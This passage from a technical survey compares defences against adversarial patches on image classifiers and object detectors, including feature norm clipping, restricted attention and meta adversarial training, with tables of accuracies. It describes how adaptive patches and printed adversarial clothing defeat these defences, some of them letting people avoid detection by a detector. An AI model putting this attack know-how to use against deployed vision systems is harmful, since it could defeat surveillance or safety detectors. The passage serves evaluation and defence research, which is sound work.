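- Begin with a loose threshold, such as $\alpha=3$, and lower it to 1.1 in stages while continuing to optimise the patch.
- Enlarge the patch. If accuracy stays high even when the patch covers almost the whole picture, the optimiser isn't working.

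Yu and colleagues' two attacks use different losses but did almost equal damage to ResNet-50. This suggests that the choice of loss was not the main limit on the damage, but both attacks depend on the same shrunken gradients.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence, though for the object detector Faster R-CNN. They optimised patterns for clothing and measured average precision for detecting people. The clipped detector scored 7.59% against a pattern made for the undefended detector and 0.91% against one made for the clipped detector. The second, white-box attack was stronger, as expected, so the gradients through the clipping layers were still usable.

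### Attacks on restricted attention

Lovisotto and colleagues warn that attacks designed for convolutional networks may be too weak for transformers. Testers should therefore attack a model with restricted attention twice, first using only the classification loss and then adding a term that rewards attention to the patch. That term should use the attention scores from before the restriction, because a cap or a softmax can bring the gradient close to zero.

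A cap on each token's attention also calls for a different attack. Once a token reaches its cap, raising its score further doesn't help, so the attacker should bring all of the patch's tokens up to the cap and then optimise the values they pass on. Attention-Fool, which targets a single key, doesn't do this for a patch that touches 16 or more tokens.

The published tests only partly show how these defences hold up against an attacker who knows them. The abstract by Hongwei Yu and colleagues doesn't mention a loss aimed at attention, and Gu and colleagues may have reused patches made without smoothing. Only the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM) is known to have been tested against attacks that target attention.

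The defence in *STRAP-ViT* alters the most unusual tokens, and the paper describes an adaptive attack on it. The attacker keeps the patch's divergence score below the highest score of any token in the clean picture, and trains the patch to withstand all three of the defence's random alterations. This lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline of 80.5%. If that means percentage points, accuracy fell to 65.5% at worst, compared with about 78% when the defence faced ordinary patches.

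The limit on the score may have made this attack weaker than necessary. The defence alters eight tokens, but a patch 50 pixels wide touches at least twice as many, so an attacker could make eight tokens conspicuous and use the others to change the answer. The reported attack could not do this because it had to keep every token inconspicuous.

### Clipping in other researchers' tests

Kang and colleagues included feature norm clipping (FNC) in their comparison, which used only pictures that the undefended network classified correctly. The table shows the original results divided by Inception-V3's clean accuracy of 77.9%, which puts them on roughly the same scale. This slightly overstates them, because a clipped network may also get right some pictures that the undefended network got wrong.

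| Inception-V3 with FNC | Original, $\alpha=1.0$ | Original, $\alpha=1.1$ | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 91.9% | 95.4% | 91.0% |
| Patch of Brown and colleagues | 75.4% | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| *LaVAN* patch | 75.5% | 75.7% | 64.8% |

FNC still helps a lot, since the undefended network kept 0% and 8.2%, but the re-test results are 11 to 15 points below the original ones. With 512 pictures, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

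Image-specific patches might explain the lower accuracy in the re-test. Kang and colleagues don't give the patch's area or say whether they used one patch for all pictures. In Yu and colleagues' own test on ResNet-50, changing from universal to image-specific patches lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 66.5% on this scale, close to the re-test result. A larger patch could have the same effect. The number of steps is a less likely explanation, because Kang and colleagues used only 100, and their *LaVAN* attack was weaker on the undefended network than the original one.

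On the transformer Swin-S, FNC kept only 6.3% and 7.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.5% without a defence. Kang and colleagues point out that FNC was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks. A more specific explanation is that layer normalisation removes differences in token length before each attention step.

FNC also made a face recognition network less robust to GDPA, an attack that optimises both the patch and its position. Accuracy under attack fell from 56.3% to 39.8% when FNC was added. Kang and colleagues suggest that processing the whole picture disrupts important facial features. However, FNC left clean accuracy at 100%, so the disruption must appear mainly when a patch is present.

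On Faster R-CNN, the result depends on patch size. Zhang and colleagues put a square patch on each person, with sides 20% as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. If the box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 12% of it. With these patches, average precision was 37.3% without FNC and at least 53.0% with it, even when the patch was adaptive.

A further test used patches with edges up to 1.5 times as long, covering up to about 26% of the box, while keeping the number of optimised pixels constant. At the largest size, FNC no longer helped against adaptive patches. It still scored above 60% against patches made for the undefended detector, so a non-adaptive test would have missed the failure.

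The comparisons by Kang, Zhang and their colleagues include neither FNS nor the attention restriction by Hongwei Yu and colleagues. The FNS code that jschenthu published attacks the network with the defence in place, so other researchers could run this test.

### Detectors and physical trials

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine defences without guarantees on eleven detectors, using universal patches made for the undefended detectors. Average precision for detecting people was 30.7% without a defence, 56.7% with Z-Mask, which covers over-active regions, and 76.5% with NutNet, the best of the nine. DIFFender did best in its designers' own comparison on classifiers but came last here, with 56.2%.

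In adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues found Z-Mask, DIFFender and PAD relatively robust. They attribute PAD's result to a complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to randomness. Either could make an attack fail even though an effective patch exists. They explain Z-Mask's result more convincingly, by saying that a patch that avoids over-activating the network also becomes less effective. Han and colleagues found the same when they penalised activation in the first layer.

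Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 kinds of printed patch in 540 frames. When the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, the defences' precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than in the digital tests because it often mistook people for patches.

Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender on ten kinds of object with stickers on them. When the objects were seen straight on, Inception-V3 classified 28.9% of frames correctly without the defence and 80.9% with it. At other angles and distances, accuracy with the defence was between 73.8% and 77.7%. They don't say that they adapted the stickers to DIFFender.

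Zhang and colleagues printed adaptive patterns on shirts and trousers worn by two people. The table gives the percentage of frames in which Faster R-CNN failed to detect the wearer. The adversarially trained detector was trained to withstand faint noise, not patches.

| Clothes made for | No defence | FNC | Adversarial training | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 96.1 | 95.3 | 5.5 | 78.9 |
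| Detector with FNC | 78.1 | 99.2 | 7.8 | 96.9 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 68.0 | 46.9 | 76.6 | 83.6 |
| All three at once | 96.1 | 98.4 | 64.8 | 87.5 |

Adversarial training appears to work very well against attackers who don't account for it, but not against those who do. FNC fails even against adversarial clothes designed to fool the undefended detector. This is consistent with FNC's success against 5% patches, because clothes cover far more of a person than a normal patch does, but it shows that a person can wear a pattern large enough to defeat FNC.

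### Training against universal patches

A defender can also train the network on universal patches. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ for which even the worst patch does little damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\big]$$

$L$ is the classification loss and $y$ the correct class. Finding the worst patch takes a full optimisation, and every change in the weights calls for a new one. Meta adversarial training (MAT), proposed by Metzen and colleagues, avoids this by keeping 1,000 patches and updating them along with the network:

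1. Draw five stored patches at random and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Improve it with five gradient steps.
3. Train the network to classify a picture with this patch correctly.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

Each stored patch has its own target class and step size, which prevents them all from exploiting the same weakness.

Metzen and colleagues tested MAT on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of pictures 64 pixels wide, with patches covering 14% of the area. They attacked each network in four ways:

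| Training | No patch | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| UAT | 49% | 9% |
| MAT, stored patches begin as noise | 58% | 23% |
| MAT, stored patches begin as pieces of photographs | 59% | 53% |

MAT loses only six points under the worst attack and improves clean accuracy. But the difference between the last two rows shows how much MAT's results depend on the patches used in training, so a new kind of attack might lower the 53%.

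MAT also worked for a traffic-light detector attacked with patches covering 0.45% of the image. The patches lowered mean average precision from 41% to 9% with ordinary training, but only to 38% with MAT.

Metzen and colleagues say MAT takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training, which is still a lot. If a backward pass takes as much compute as one to two forward passes, the five selections and five gradient steps make each training step take roughly six to eight times as much as usual. Training on ImageNet would take even more, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has twelve times as many pixels as one from Tiny ImageNet. FNC avoids this extra training, but a defender could also combine it with MAT, as Yu and colleagues combined it with DOA.

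### Which results can be compared

In the next table, rows with the same letter come from the same test and can be compared directly, except for one row in test A, which uses a different kind of patch. Each robust accuracy is the lowest among the main attacks in that test, with the undefended model's result in brackets. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Test | Defence | Data and model | Patch area | Patch type | Adaptive | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
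|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FNC, $\alpha=1.1$ | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | Universal | Yes | 73.3 | 59.5 (0.3) |
| A | PatchGuard | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | Universal | Yes | 67.0 | 31.6 (0.3) |
| A | Local gradient smoothing | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | Universal | Yes | 69.8 | 0.6 (0.3) |
| A | FNC, $\alpha=1.0$ | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | Image-specific | Yes | 72.4 | 50.6 (–) |
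| B | FNC | ImageNet, Inception-V3 | – | – | Yes | 91.0 | 61.3 (0.0) |
| B | Local gradient smoothing | ImageNet, Inception-V3 | – | – | Yes | 87.9 | 50.4 (0.0) |
| B | DIFFender | ImageNet, Inception-V3 | – | – | Yes | 91.4 | 71.9 (0.0) |
| C | FNC | ImageNet, Swin-S | – | – | Yes | 91.8 | 6.3 (1.6) |
| C | DIFFender | ImageNet, Swin-S | – | – | Yes | 93.8 | 85.9 (1.6) |
| D | MAT | Tiny ImageNet | 14% | Universal | Yes | 59 | 53 (2) |
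| E | FNC | Rendered people, Faster R-CNN | Clothes | Universal | Yes | 89.1 | 0.9 (0.0) |
| F | Z-Mask | People, eleven detectors | Varies | Universal | No | – | 56.7 (30.7) |
| G | RAM | ADE20K, SegFormer | – | Image-specific | Yes | – | 13.9 (7.6) |
| G | Smoothed attention | ADE20K, SegFormer | – | Image-specific | Yes | – | 3.2 (7.6) |
| H | *STRAP-ViT* | ImageNet, ViT-B | 5% | Universal | No | 80.1 | 78.3 (0.3) |
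| I | *Filtered-ViT* | ImageNet, ViT | 1% | Image-specific | Not stated | – | 53.2 (–) |
| J | PatchCleanser | ImageNet, ViT-B | 2% | Any | Certified | 83.9 | 62.1 (–) |
| J | Smoothed ViT-B | ImageNet, ViT-B | 2% | Any | Certified | 69.3 | 38.3 (–) |

Tests B and C count only pictures that the undefended model classified correctly, so their percentages are higher than they would be in test A. Tests E and F measure average precision, and the clean figure in test E is for people in randomly patterned clothes. Test G counts correctly labelled pixels. *Filtered-ViT* uses a stricter count of correct answers, so its figure can't be ranked against those in other rows.

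Tests A and H both use ImageNet and universal patches covering 5% of the picture, but the patches in test H were not adapted to the defence, so 78.3% doesn't show that *STRAP-ViT* is more robust than FNC. *STRAP-ViT* ranks a similar figure, 78.8%, above PatchCleanser's 62.1%. But 78.8% is the accuracy against one unadapted patch, while 62.1% is guaranteed against every patch of the stated size.
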